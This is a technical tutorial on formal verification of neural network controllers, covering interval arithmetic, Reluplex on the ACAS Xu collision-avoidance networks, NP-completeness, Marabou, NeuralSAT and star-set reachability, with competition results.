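# Reachability, optimization and search in the verification of neural network controllers

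## What is checked, and the three ways of checking it

A neural controller is a neural network that maps the measured state of a physical system, called the plant, to a control command. In adaptive cruise control, for instance, the state includes the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and the command is an acceleration. Training adjusts the network's weights until it performs well on examples or in simulation, but this does not guarantee a safe command in every state the plant can reach. Neural network verification aims to provide a guarantee by proof. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification, a precise statement about the network's behaviour, and tries either to prove the statement for every input in a given region or to find an input for which it is false.

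### The network and the specification

Most work on verification concerns feedforward networks, in which numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers from input to output. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants called biases, and applies an activation function to the result. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the layer with number i as

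zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where z₀ is the network's input x and the last z is its output y. The activation function σ in most of the networks that verifiers handle is the ReLU, max(0, z), which is off (zero) for negative z and on (equal to z) for positive z. A choice of on or off for every ReLU is an activation pattern, and within one pattern the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore a patchwork of linear pieces, though the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

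The specification has the form

x in X implies f(x) in Y,

where f is the function that the network computes, X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, X is a polytope, a region with flat faces such as a box, and Y is a polytope or everything outside one. For an image classifier, X might contain all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and Y all outputs that give the photograph's correct label the highest score. For a controller, X is a region of states and Y a range of safe commands.

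A controller with two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand. Its plant has one state x, which starts somewhere in [-1, 1], and each step adds the command u to the state:

x' = x + u.

The controller computes u = -h1 + 0.5 h2, with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(-x). If x is positive or zero, then h1 = x and h2 = 0, so u = -x and the next state x' is 0. If x is negative, then h1 = 0 and h2 = -x, so u = -0.5x and x' = 0.5x. Over all starting states in [-1, 1], the next state therefore takes exactly the values in [-0.5, 0].

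This example has two specifications. Specification A requires x' to lie in [-0.6, 0.1], and it holds with a margin of 0.1 on either side. Specification B requires x' to be at least -0.4, and it fails for every x below -0.8. For example, the plant moves from x = -1 to x' = -0.5.

### Open loop and closed loop

An open-loop question concerns the network alone. An example is "Does u stay within [-1, 0.5] for every x in [-1, 1]?", and for the small controller the answer is yes. A closed-loop question concerns the network and the plant together, because each command changes the state and the new state determines the next command. Two annual competitions divide these questions between them. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) poses open-loop problems, whereas their ARCH-COMP category covers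 networks that control a moving system. In one of their benchmarks, a car follows another car that suddenly slows down, and it must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds, so a proof has to cover fifty consecutive commands.

Real plants move in continuous time, and the benchmarks describe them with differential equations, but many analyses use discrete steps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the plant as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) and the controller as uₜ = π(xₜ), then combines them into one map, g(x) = f(x, π(x)). The closed loop is g applied repeatedly. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds a bounded disturbance at each step and defines the system as safe if every run enters a goal set within a fixed horizon and no run touches an unsafe set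 at any step. Control engineers call this a reach-avoid specification.

Specifications A and B fall between the two kinds of question because they involve the plant, but only for a single step. A verifier for networks can handle them if the user appends the plant's equation to the network as one more layer. However, an open-loop result about the commands does not by itself establish that the system stays safe over time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, points out this limit for open-loop tools in general.

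### Why testing points is not enough

The obvious way to check a controller is to run it on sample states. In specification B, the failing states make up one tenth of the interval [-1, 1], so a random test has one chance in ten of hitting them, and ten random tests miss them about a third of the time. One failing state is enough to refute the specification. If B instead required x' to be at least -0.4999, only states below -0.9998 would fail. These make up one ten-thousandth of the interval, so a thousand random tests would all succeed about nine times out of ten. For specification A every test succeeds, but an engineer would probably see the same results if failures were very rare. The input set contains infinitely many points, or at least far too many to try, so successful tests cannot prove a specification unless something else bounds the network's behaviour between the tested points.

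The same holds for runs of a closed loop, and for plants in continuous time a simulation also only approximates the solution of the differential equation. The team behind CORA, a reachability tool in the 2026 competition, first simulates random runs to look for violations. When it finds one, it repeats the run with reachability analysis because, as the team notes in the report by Sasaki and colleagues, simulations are not sound. Sampling is still the way to find failures that takes the least computation. In the experiments of *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), uniform sampling found most of the failing runs, and more computationally intensive analysis was used where sampling had found none.

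### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to say something about all inputs at once is to compute with ranges instead of numbers. Suppose that a neuron has weights wₖ and bias b, and that its k-th input lies between lₖ and rₖ. Write w⁺ for max(w, 0) and w⁻ for min(w, 0). Before the activation function, the neuron's value lies between

L = Σₖ (wₖ⁺ lₖ + wₖ⁻ rₖ) + b and R = Σₖ (wₖ⁺ rₖ + wₖ⁻ lₖ) + b.

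Multiplying an input's range by a positive weight keeps its ends in order, and multiplying by a negative weight swaps them. Since the ReLU never decreases, a range of [L, R] before activation becomes [max(0, L), max(0, R)] after it. A verifier repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for every output.

For the small controller the calculation takes four lines:

- x lies in [-1, 1], so h1 = ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
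- -x lies in [-1, 1], so h2 = ReLU(-x) lies in [0, 1].
- u = -h1 + 0.5 h2 lies in [-1 + 0, 0 + 0.5] = [-1, 0.5].
- x' = x + u lies in [-1 - 1, 1 + 0.5] = [-2, 1.5].

The result is correct because every reachable next state lies in [-2, 1.5], but this interval is seven times as wide as the true range [-0.5, 0] and too wide to prove specification A.

Reaching the lower end, -2, would require x = -1, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. But at x = -1 the first ReLU is off and the second is on, so h1 = 0 and h2 = 1. The upper end, 1.5, would require x = 1, h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, but at x = 1 the actual values are h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. The formulas take the range of each quantity separately, so they allow every combination of x, h1 and h2 in a three-dimensional box, although the combinations that can occur form only a bent line inside it. In this example the range for u is exact, since u = -1 occurs at x = 1 and u = 0.5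 at x = -1. The overestimate comes entirely from the last line, where the plant adds x to a command that itself depends on x.

A little algebra confirms the diagnosis. Any number x equals ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x), so x = h1 - h2, and substitution gives

x' = h1 - h2 - h1 + 0.5 h2 = -0.5 h2.

Interval arithmetic on this version returns [-0.5, 0], which is exact. The plant and the controller have not changed, but each quantity that depends on x now occurs only once. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation for networks in general, saying that interval arithmetic drops the dependencies between neurons. They describe a remedy, symbolic propagation, which carries expressions in terms of the input through the layers instead of numbers.

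Another remedy is to cut the input set into cells and treat each cell separately. If the cells have width w and none of them straddles zero, the ranges for x' together fill [-0.5 - 0.5w, w]. With w = 0.1 this is [-0.55, 0.1], which fits inside specification A, so twenty cells are enough for a proof. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the same grid over five variables would need 20⁵ cells, or 3.2 million. MaxSens, a method in the survey, grids the input this way and therefore scales poorly with the input dimension.

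Liu and colleagues measured the trade-off between speed and tightness of bounds on two networks, each with ten hidden layers of twenty neurons. On the network trained to recognise handwritten digits, interval arithmetic took 97 microseconds, while a method that computes bounds by solving linear programs took about 30 seconds. Interval arithmetic gave the loosest bounds of the techniques compared, and the linear programs gave the tightest. With most techniques, the bounds grew looser with depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that two networks are a weak basis for ranking the techniques.

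In a closed loop the slack also grows from step to step, because each step starts from the range computed for the previous one. In the small example, interval arithmetic starts the second step from [-2, 1.5] and yields [-3.5, 2.5], while the controller has brought the state closer to zero and the true range has shrunk to [-0.25, 0].

### Verdicts, soundness and completeness

A verifier can return one of three verdicts. The software that Li and colleagues describe returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and the survey by Liu and colleagues uses "holds", "violated" and "unknown". Competition results often use "unsat" and "sat" instead, because the problem files describe the counterexamples rather than the desired behaviour (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no counterexample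 exists, so the specification holds, and "sat" means that one exists, so the specification fails. In the 2025 competition, a correct verdict of either kind earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned none, and a wrong verdict lost 150.

Some methods return more than a verdict. Liu and colleagues distinguish a counterexample, the reachable set of outputs, and the largest disturbance to a chosen input for which the specification still holds. For specification B around x = 0, that disturbance is 0.8. The input set extends to a distance of 1 from x = 0, so B fails.

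A verifier is sound if it returns "verified" only when the specification holds. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. Liu and colleagues use these definitions to sort the methods in their survey, though its introduction instead calls an algorithm complete if it states that a property holds whenever it does. That definition allows an "unknown" when the property fails. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) requires only that a reported violation be real. This is sufficient for the yes-or-no verifiers the paper considers, but a tool that always returned "unknown" would also count as complete.

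Interval arithmetic on specification A is sound but not complete. The range [-2, 1.5] extends beyond [-0.6, 0.1], but the part outside may contain no reachable state, so the verdict should be "unknown". The survey's reachability code returns "violated" in this situation, as it did in an experiment on a network from a very early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The property tested holds, but MaxSens returned "violated" after 0.44 seconds. Reluplex, a complete method, returned "holds" after 2,911 seconds, while two other complete methods, NSVerify and MIPVerify, had reached no verdict by the 24-hour limit. ConvDual, which is incomplete, returned the correct answer in less than a millisecond. An incomplete method may thus do very well on a particular problem, but its "violated" is weak evidence unless it comes with a counterexample. The running times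 are a poor guide to the speed of the original tools, since Liu and colleagues wrote their versions to be readable rather than fast.

When tools disagree, VNN-COMP applies the corresponding rule that a tool reporting a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. Checking that input takes one evaluation of the network. A "verified" verdict has no comparably simple check, which is why soundness matters so much in a verifier.

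### Reachability, optimization and search

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the network's size. Existing methods differ in how they try to avoid the worst case. The survey by Liu and colleagues (2019, revised 2020) traces them to three basic ideas.

Reachability methods compute the set of outputs layer by layer and check whether it lies inside Y. They either compute the set exactly, by following every linear piece of the network, or enclose it in a simpler set, called an over-approximation. Interval arithmetic gives the crudest enclosure. For the small controller, an exact method would return two pieces: the point 0 from the non-negative states and the interval [-0.5, 0] from the negative ones. It would verify A and falsify B. This is easy with only two neurons, but a large network has too many pieces for exact computation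 to be practical. The survey's version of ExactReach did not finish on any of 150 properties of digit classifiers within 2,500 seconds each.

Optimization methods look for a violation of the specification. They write the network as a set of constraints, add the requirements that the input lie in X and the output lie outside Y, and pass these to a solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the specification holds. For specification B, the solver would look for an x in [-1, 1] with x' below -0.4 and might return x = -0.9, which gives x' = -0.45. For A, it would find no solution. These conclusions depend on encoding the ReLUs exactly, which requires variables that can only be 0 or 1. A relaxation, which replaces the exact constraints with looser ones, takes less computation to solve, but its solution may not correspond to any real input.

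Liu and colleagues divide optimization methods into primal and dual. Primal methods work directly on the constraints, while dual methods work on a companion problem with much simpler constraints and a more complicated objective. Any feasible solution to the companion problem gives a valid bound on the original optimum. ConvDual is fast because it takes the bound from one fixed feasible solution instead of solving the companion problem. All the dual methods in the survey use relaxations and are incomplete.

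Search methods break the problem into parts, either by splitting the input set into smaller regions or by fixing individual ReLUs as on or off. They stop as soon as one part yields a counterexample or all parts are proved safe. In the small example, the pattern "h1 off, h2 on" covers the states from -1 to 0 and makes x' equal to 0.5x, while the opposite pattern covers the states from 0 to 1 and makes x' equal to 0. The other two patterns can occur only at x = 0. Each part still needs a reachability or optimization step to prove it safe or find a counterexample, so search appears in the survey only in combination with other methods, which gives five groups in all.

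| Group | What the verifier computes | Methods in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The set of outputs, or an enclosure of it, layer by layer | ExactReach, Ai2, MaxSens |
| Primal optimization | A solution to linear or mixed-integer constraints that encode the network | NSVerify, MIPVerify, ILP |
| Dual optimization | A bound on the output from a simplified companion problem | Duality, ConvDual, Certify |
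| Search and reachability | Enclosures or bounds, combined with a search for a failing input | ReluVal, Neurify, Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip, DLV |
| Search and optimization | Optimization problems, combined with a search over inputs or activation patterns | Reluplex, Planet, BaB, Sherlock |

Strong and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the survey, use the same scheme but do not divide optimization, so they have four categories. Other divisions are possible, and many later tools fit more than one row.

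The survey by Liu and colleagues covers networks on their own. It expressly excludes the safety and stability of closed loops, methods that generate tests, and the effects of floating-point rounding. Sorting closed-loop verifiers by the same three ideas therefore extends the classification beyond what was claimed for it. The extension has some precedent, since NSVerify began as a method for closed-loop systems and the survey reviews only the part that deals with a single network. It also needs some care, because a closed-loop verifier has to bound the plant as well as the network, and a nonlinear plant does not break into linear pieces as a ReLU network does.

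Kochenderfer and Barrett, who co-wrote the survey, now use a different division for closed loops. With Akinwande, they separate propagative solvers, which carry an enclosure of the state forward from step to step, from combinatorial solvers, which encode the plant and the network together as one mixed-integer program. The first group corresponds roughly to reachability and the second to optimization. Akinwande and colleagues judge that propagative solvers lose too much precision and that combinatorial solvers do not scale to large networks. Their own algorithm adds search by splitting both the states of the plant and the ReLUs of the controller, and it bounds each part by propagation.

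## Search over activation patterns: Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

A ReLU network is linear within each activation pattern, so a verifier could check a specification by solving linear problems for each pattern in turn. But a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical method has to avoid nearly all of them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a search algorithm that avoided enough of them to prove properties of networks designed for aircraft.

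### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu issues turning advice to an unmanned aircraft, the ownship, when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about storing it on certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks. The array of 45 prototype networks that Katz and colleagues examined takes up less than 3 megabytes.

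Seven numbers describe an encounter. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the developers reduced to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. This gives 5 × 9 = 45 networks. The other five numbers are the inputs of the selected network:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
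- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v, the speed of the ownship in feet per second
- w, the speed of the intruder in feet per second

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

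Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship, the advisory is not "clear of conflict". If c is the score for "clear of conflict" and s₁ to s₄ are the other scores, the property is

One of the properties that Reluplex was used to check on the ACAS Xu networks concerns an intruder that is almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft carrying the system. The intruder is 1500 to 1800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of the aircraft's heading on either side, and its own heading differs from the aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians. The aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or faster, and the intruder at 960 or faster. The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so the property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be higher than at least one of the scores for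 the four turn advisories.

At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at at least 1,940 feet per second, so they cover the remaining distance in less than a second. A counterexample is an input in this region with c ≤ s₁, c ≤ s₂, c ≤ s₃ and c ≤ s₄. These inequalities are linear, which suits a solver for linear problems. The property applies to 42 of the networks. The other three are for encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds.

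All ten properties are open-loop. Katz and colleagues left to future work the proof that an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex looks for an input that satisfies the input conditions and violates the output condition. It gives every ReLU two variables, b for the value before activation and h for the value after it. Linear equations connect each b to the h variables of the previous layer. The only nonlinear constraints are then the ReLUs themselves, h = max(0, b). The search has four ingredients:

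1. Solve the linear part. Reluplex sets the ReLU constraints aside, apart from h ≥ 0, and runs simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and always satisfies the equations. It moves variables that are out of bounds back into range, and it rearranges the equations when the variable it needs to change depends on others. If a variable is out of bounds and no change can bring it closer, this part of the search contains no counterexample.
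2. Repair a violated ReLU. When all bounds hold, Reluplex looks for a ReLU with h ≠ max(0, b) and changes one of the two values to match the other. This can push other variables out of bounds, in which case simplex runs again. If every ReLU constraint holds, the current values describe a real computation of the network and the input is a counterexample.
3. Split a stubborn ReLU. After five repairs of the same ReLU, the implementation considers two cases. In one the ReLU is on, so b ≥ 0 and h = b. In the other it is off, so b ≤ 0 and h = 0. Both cases are linear in that ReLU.
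4. Tighten bounds. During the search, Reluplex applies interval arithmetic to the simplex equations to narrow the range of each variable. If the range of b becomes entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU is settled without a split.

The small controller shows why repairs alone are not enough. Its equations are b1 = x, b2 = -x and x' = x - h1 + 0.5 h2. Suppose the query is x' ≤ -0.45, a clear violation of specification B. All values start at zero, so x' is too large. Simplex can lower x to -0.45, which gives x' = -0.45 and satisfies all the bounds. But b2 is now 0.45 while h2 is still 0, which violates the second ReLU. The repair raises h2 to 0.45. To keep x' at -0.45, x must then fall to -0.675, which raises b2 to 0.675 and violates the ReLU again. Further repairs take x to -0.7875 and then to about -0.844. Each one halves the distance to -0.9, but none reaches it.

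A split ends this at once. With the second ReLU on, h2 equals -x and the equation becomes x' = 0.5x - h1. Setting h1 = 0 gives x = -0.9, and both ReLU constraints hold. Moving a different variable could have led to a different sequence. In a worked example by Katz and colleagues, repairs find the solution without a split.

The same split also determines whether the first ReLU is active, since x and -x cannot both be positive. The search therefore has only two branches, one for each activation pattern that covers more than a single point.

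Linear programs in these two branches decide both specifications. With the second ReLU on, x' ranges from -0.5 to 0, and with it off, x' is always 0. This proves A. The minimum of -0.5 occurs at x = -1 and is below -0.4, so x = -1 is a counterexample to B. Reluplex runs only the phase of simplex that finds a feasible point, so the run above could stop at x = -0.9 without looking for the worst violation.

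### Results in 2017

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 171 queries, each pairing one property with one network. Reluplex verified the property in 130 queries, falsified it in 36 and timed out on five. The times and splits below are totals over the networks on which it did not time out.

| Property | Requirement | Verdicts | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1500 | 41 verified, 4 timeouts | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
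| 2 | Same encounters: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 verified, 35 falsified | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 verified | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 verified | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 verified | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 verified | 50.1 | 548,496 |
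| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 falsified | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 verified | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Intruder far away, on another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 verified | 5.5 | 88,520 |

The completed queries took about ten days of computation in total. Property 4 took five minutes per network on average, while property 6 took more than two days on a single network. The networks are all the same size, so much of this variation probably comes from the input regions. Property 4 fixes the intruder's heading and allows distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. Property 6 allows distances between 12,000 and 62,000 feet and a wide range of directions. Property 7, which timed out, covers all distances up to 60,760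 feet and every direction and heading. In a separate test on small regions around chosen inputs, Reluplex took 6 seconds to show that disturbances of up to 0.01 left one advisory unchanged. It took about four hours for disturbances of up to 0.1 around the same input.

Much of Reluplex's success came from bound tightening. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. The implementation also traced contradictions back to the splits that caused them. For example, if the fifth of eight nested splits was responsible, Reluplex could undo the last three without exploring their other cases.

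Reluplex did much better than general-purpose tools in a preliminary comparison on eight easy queries, each of which had a solution. It solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds on each. The optimizer Gurobi, with a limit of four hours, quickly solved the three queries that did not require it to split cases and timed out on the other five. Two of the four logic solvers solved two queries each, and the other two solved none.

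Not all 36 counterexamples revealed faults. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. They report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so property 2 was stricter than necessary. The counterexample to property 8, however, confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

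Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but the implementation used floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have been too slow. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 simplex pivots and rebuilt the equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues state that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee soundness.

### Why the worst case is exponential

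No refinement of the search is likely to remove the exponential worst case, because ReLU networks can encode logic problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. One such problem, 3-SAT, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values to a formula's variables makes every clause in the formula true. Each clause contains three literals, which are variables or their negations, and is true if at least one of them is true.

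Katz and colleagues translate such a formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The negation of r is 1 - r. For a clause with literals q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 - max(0, 1 - (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three literals in a clause are 0, the clause's value y is 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = 1. The network then adds the values of all n clauses, and the sum equals n only if every clause holds. A verifier that searches for an input with output n is therefore searching for an assignment that satisfies the formula.

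The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, so the construction must also exclude values between 0 and 1. Otherwise, setting every variable to 0.5 would make every literal 0.5 and every clause 1, and every formula would appear to have a solution. To exclude these values, the appendix of *Reluplex* adds a small network that computes max(0, ε - x) + max(0, x - 1 + ε) for a very small ε and must return a value in [0, ε]. The printed formula does not exclude 0.5, because it returns 0 there, which is in the allowed range. The conclusion still holds, because x - max(0, 2x - 1) equals the smaller of x and 1 - x, and requiring this to be zero leaves only 0 and 1.

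An algorithm that verified all ReLU networks in polynomial time would also solve all 3-SAT problems in polynomial time, so verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. The problem is also in NP, because one evaluation of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample. It is therefore NP-complete, though the networks that engineers build are not necessarily among the hard cases.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in the 2025 competition consists of networks made from such formulas. Kaulen and colleagues describe 100 random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, half of which have a solution. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, at most 700 in total. One output evaluates the formula and another rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. Because the correct verdicts are known in advance, the benchmark also tests the verifiers for bugs.

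NeuralSAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN answered all 100 instances correctly. PyRAT found all 50 solutions but proved only 9 of the 50 formulas without a solution. Proving that a formula has no solution requires excluding every combination of values, while finding a solution can take only one branch. SobolBox, which samples inputs and refines the most promising ones, found ten solutions and received 33 penalties for incorrect or unsupported answers. The perfect scores are consistent with NP-completeness, which concerns how the effort grows over all possible formulas and allows some formulas with 100 variables to be easy.

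### Marabou and NeuralSAT

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a new implementation of the same procedure. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool still splits ReLUs into cases but has replaced the repair step. The new default, DeepSoI, adds up the violations of all ReLU constraints and tries to reduce this total by randomized search, with a convex solver handling the rest. If the total reaches zero, DeepSoI has found a counterexample. If not, Marabou splits the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. It also computes bounds for the whole network layer by layer on entering each new branch, whereas Reluplex tightened bounds one simplex equation at a time.

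By default, Marabou's parallel mode divides the input region instead of the activation patterns when a network has at most ten inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do. Researchers have also used Marabou to analyze controllers over several steps. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, it detected infinite loops in a robot's navigation by searching for a state to which the robot always returns within a fixed number of steps.

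Marabou can also produce a certificate for a "verified" verdict, which would otherwise be hard to check. The certificate records the tree of splits and, for each final branch, a linear equation that the bounds on the variables contradict. In the small controller, for example, a violation of A at the lower end would require x' to be -0.6 or less. The branch with the second ReLU on contains the equation 0.5x - x' = 0, but x ≥ -1 and x' ≤ -0.6 make the left side at least 0.1, so the branch has no solution. A separate program can check this with simple arithmetic. In 2024, Marabou could produce certificates with only some of its features, and not in parallel mode.

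NeuralSAT reuses more information from failed branches. In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer adapted it from solvers for logical formulas containing arithmetic. It represents the state of each ReLU by a true-or-false variable. According to *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), NeuralSAT repeatedly chooses a state for one ReLU, derives the states of others by logic, and checks with linear programming and approximate bounds whether a counterexample is still possible. If none is possible, it identifies a combination of states responsible for the conflict, records a clause that forbids this combination, and backtracks.

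In the small controller, turning both ReLUs on leaves only x = 0, where neither specification fails. NeuralSAT could record this as the clause "the first is off or the second is off". Choosing "on" for the first would then immediately set the second to "off". In a network with 300 ReLUs, a clause about k of them excludes 2³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ activation patterns. Reluplex's conflict analysis undid unnecessary splits on the current branch, whereas a learned clause also prevents the same conflict on later branches. Wu and colleagues were still working on full clause learning for Marabou in 2024.

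Duong and colleagues report that clause learning clearly helped on a set of difficult benchmarks. NeuralSAT's perfect score on SAT ReLU is weak evidence for this claim, because NeuralSAT also computes approximate bounds and runs on a graphics processor, and because CORA achieved the same score by enclosing reachable sets and splitting both inputs and neurons.

### The same networks in 2025

The 2025 competition reused the ACAS Xu networks and all ten properties. It paired each of the first four properties with all 45 networks and each of the other six with one network, for a total of 186 instances. The original verification times had ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. Kaulen and colleagues set a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Marabou was not among the seven tools that received scores.

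| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 99.5% |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 98.4% |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 86.6% |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 59.1% |

SobolBox returns "unsat" when its sampling finds no violation, so its 118 "verified" answers are not proofs. It received a penalty on one instance.

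The competition's list of run times appears to follow the order of the properties and networks, so the first 45 instances are probably property 1. All 45 hold, as expected for that property. α,β-CROWN took about 8 seconds on each, including about 6 seconds of start-up time. In 2017, Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network on this property and timed out on four networks. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor. But nnenum, which computes reachable sets, ran on ordinary processors and finished most of the same instances in less than 4 seconds.

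If this reading of the list is right, property 3 fails on exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues excluded. Property 2 fails on 33 of the 36 networks they tested, although they reported 35 violations. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it could be rounding errors in the 2017 implementation or small differences in how the two efforts encoded the property.

Solving times differed widely between tools, even among those that solved every instance. On one instance, NeuralSAT took 114 seconds to find a counterexample, just within the time limit, while nnenum took 1.2 seconds and PyRAT found none.

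## Reachable sets of a network: star sets on ACAS Xu

Reluplex starts from a violation and looks for an input that causes it. nnenum, which solved every ACAS Xu instance in the 2025 competition, instead computes the set of outputs reachable from the input region. The performance of this approach depends on how a program stores a set of points and what it does when a ReLU bends the set.

### How a set passes through a layer

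The linear step of a layer, which applies the weights and biases, can rotate, stretch or flatten a set but keeps the set's faces flat. A program can compute the result exactly. The ReLU then acts on one coordinate at a time. If a neuron's value is positive for every point in the set, the ReLU changes nothing, and if it is negative for every point, the ReLU sets the coordinate to zero. A neuron whose value can have either sign is called unstable, and its ReLU leaves one part of the set unchanged and flattens the other, so the resulting set has a bend.

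In a layer with two unstable neurons, for example, the part of the set where both values are positive stays the same. The parts where only one value is positive are projected onto the axes, and the part where both are negative maps to the origin.

A program can cut the set where the neuron's value is zero and carry both pieces forward, which is exact, or it can enclose the bent set in a single set with no bend, which gives an over-approximation. Both methods need to apply linear maps and find the range of a coordinate, and the exact method also needs to make cuts. A single run may repeat these operations millions of times, so their efficiency matters a great deal.

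### Polytopes, zonotopes and star sets

The most direct way to store a polytope is as a list of its faces, that is, as all points x with

Cx ≤ d,

where each row of C and d describes one face. A cut only adds a row. Linear maps are the difficulty. ExactReach, an early exact method, stores sets in this form, and the version that Liu and colleagues wrote converts the faces to a list of corners, maps every corner and converts the result back. The list of corners can be very long, since a box in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners.

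A zonotope is a cube after a linear map and a shift:

x = c + Gα, with every αⱼ between -1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre, and the columns g₁, g₂, … of the matrix G are the generators. A layer's linear step turns c into Wc + b and G into WG, which takes only matrix multiplication. Finding ranges takes even less work, because the largest value of v·x over the zonotope is v·c + Σⱼ |v·gⱼ|. But a zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it cannot represent a triangle, and cutting one usually leaves two pieces that are not zonotopes.

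A star set keeps the formula and replaces the cube with any polytope:

x = c + Gα, with Cα ≤ d.

The linear step again changes only c and G. To cut the set with the condition Hx ≤ g, a program adds the row (HG)α ≤ g - Hc to the constraints on α. However, finding the range of a coordinate now requires linear programming.

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 50 neurons in each hidden layer. The star for a hidden layer is therefore a 50-dimensional set with only five free parameters. Exact splitting adds constraints on these parameters but no new parameters, so α still identifies the original input at the output layer.

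### Splitting at every unstable neuron

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, built an exact method on star sets and released it in a tool called NNV. For each neuron, NNV computes the range of values by linear programming. If the range is positive, it leaves the star unchanged. If the range is negative, it sets the neuron's coordinate to zero. If the range contains both signs, it splits the star in two and sets the coordinate to zero in the negative part. After the last layer, it intersects each remaining star with the outputs that violate the specification, and uses one more linear program per star to check whether the intersection is empty. The specification holds if all the intersections are empty.

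For the small controller, the initial star is x = α with α between -1 and 1. The first ReLU receives α, which can have either sign, so the method cuts the star at zero. In the half with α ≥ 0, the second ReLU receives -α, which is never positive, and no further cut is necessary. In the other half, -α is never negative. The result is two stars instead of four:

- For α in [0, 1], h1 = α and h2 = 0, so x' = 0.
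- For α in [-1, 0], h1 = 0 and h2 = -α, so x' = 0.5α.

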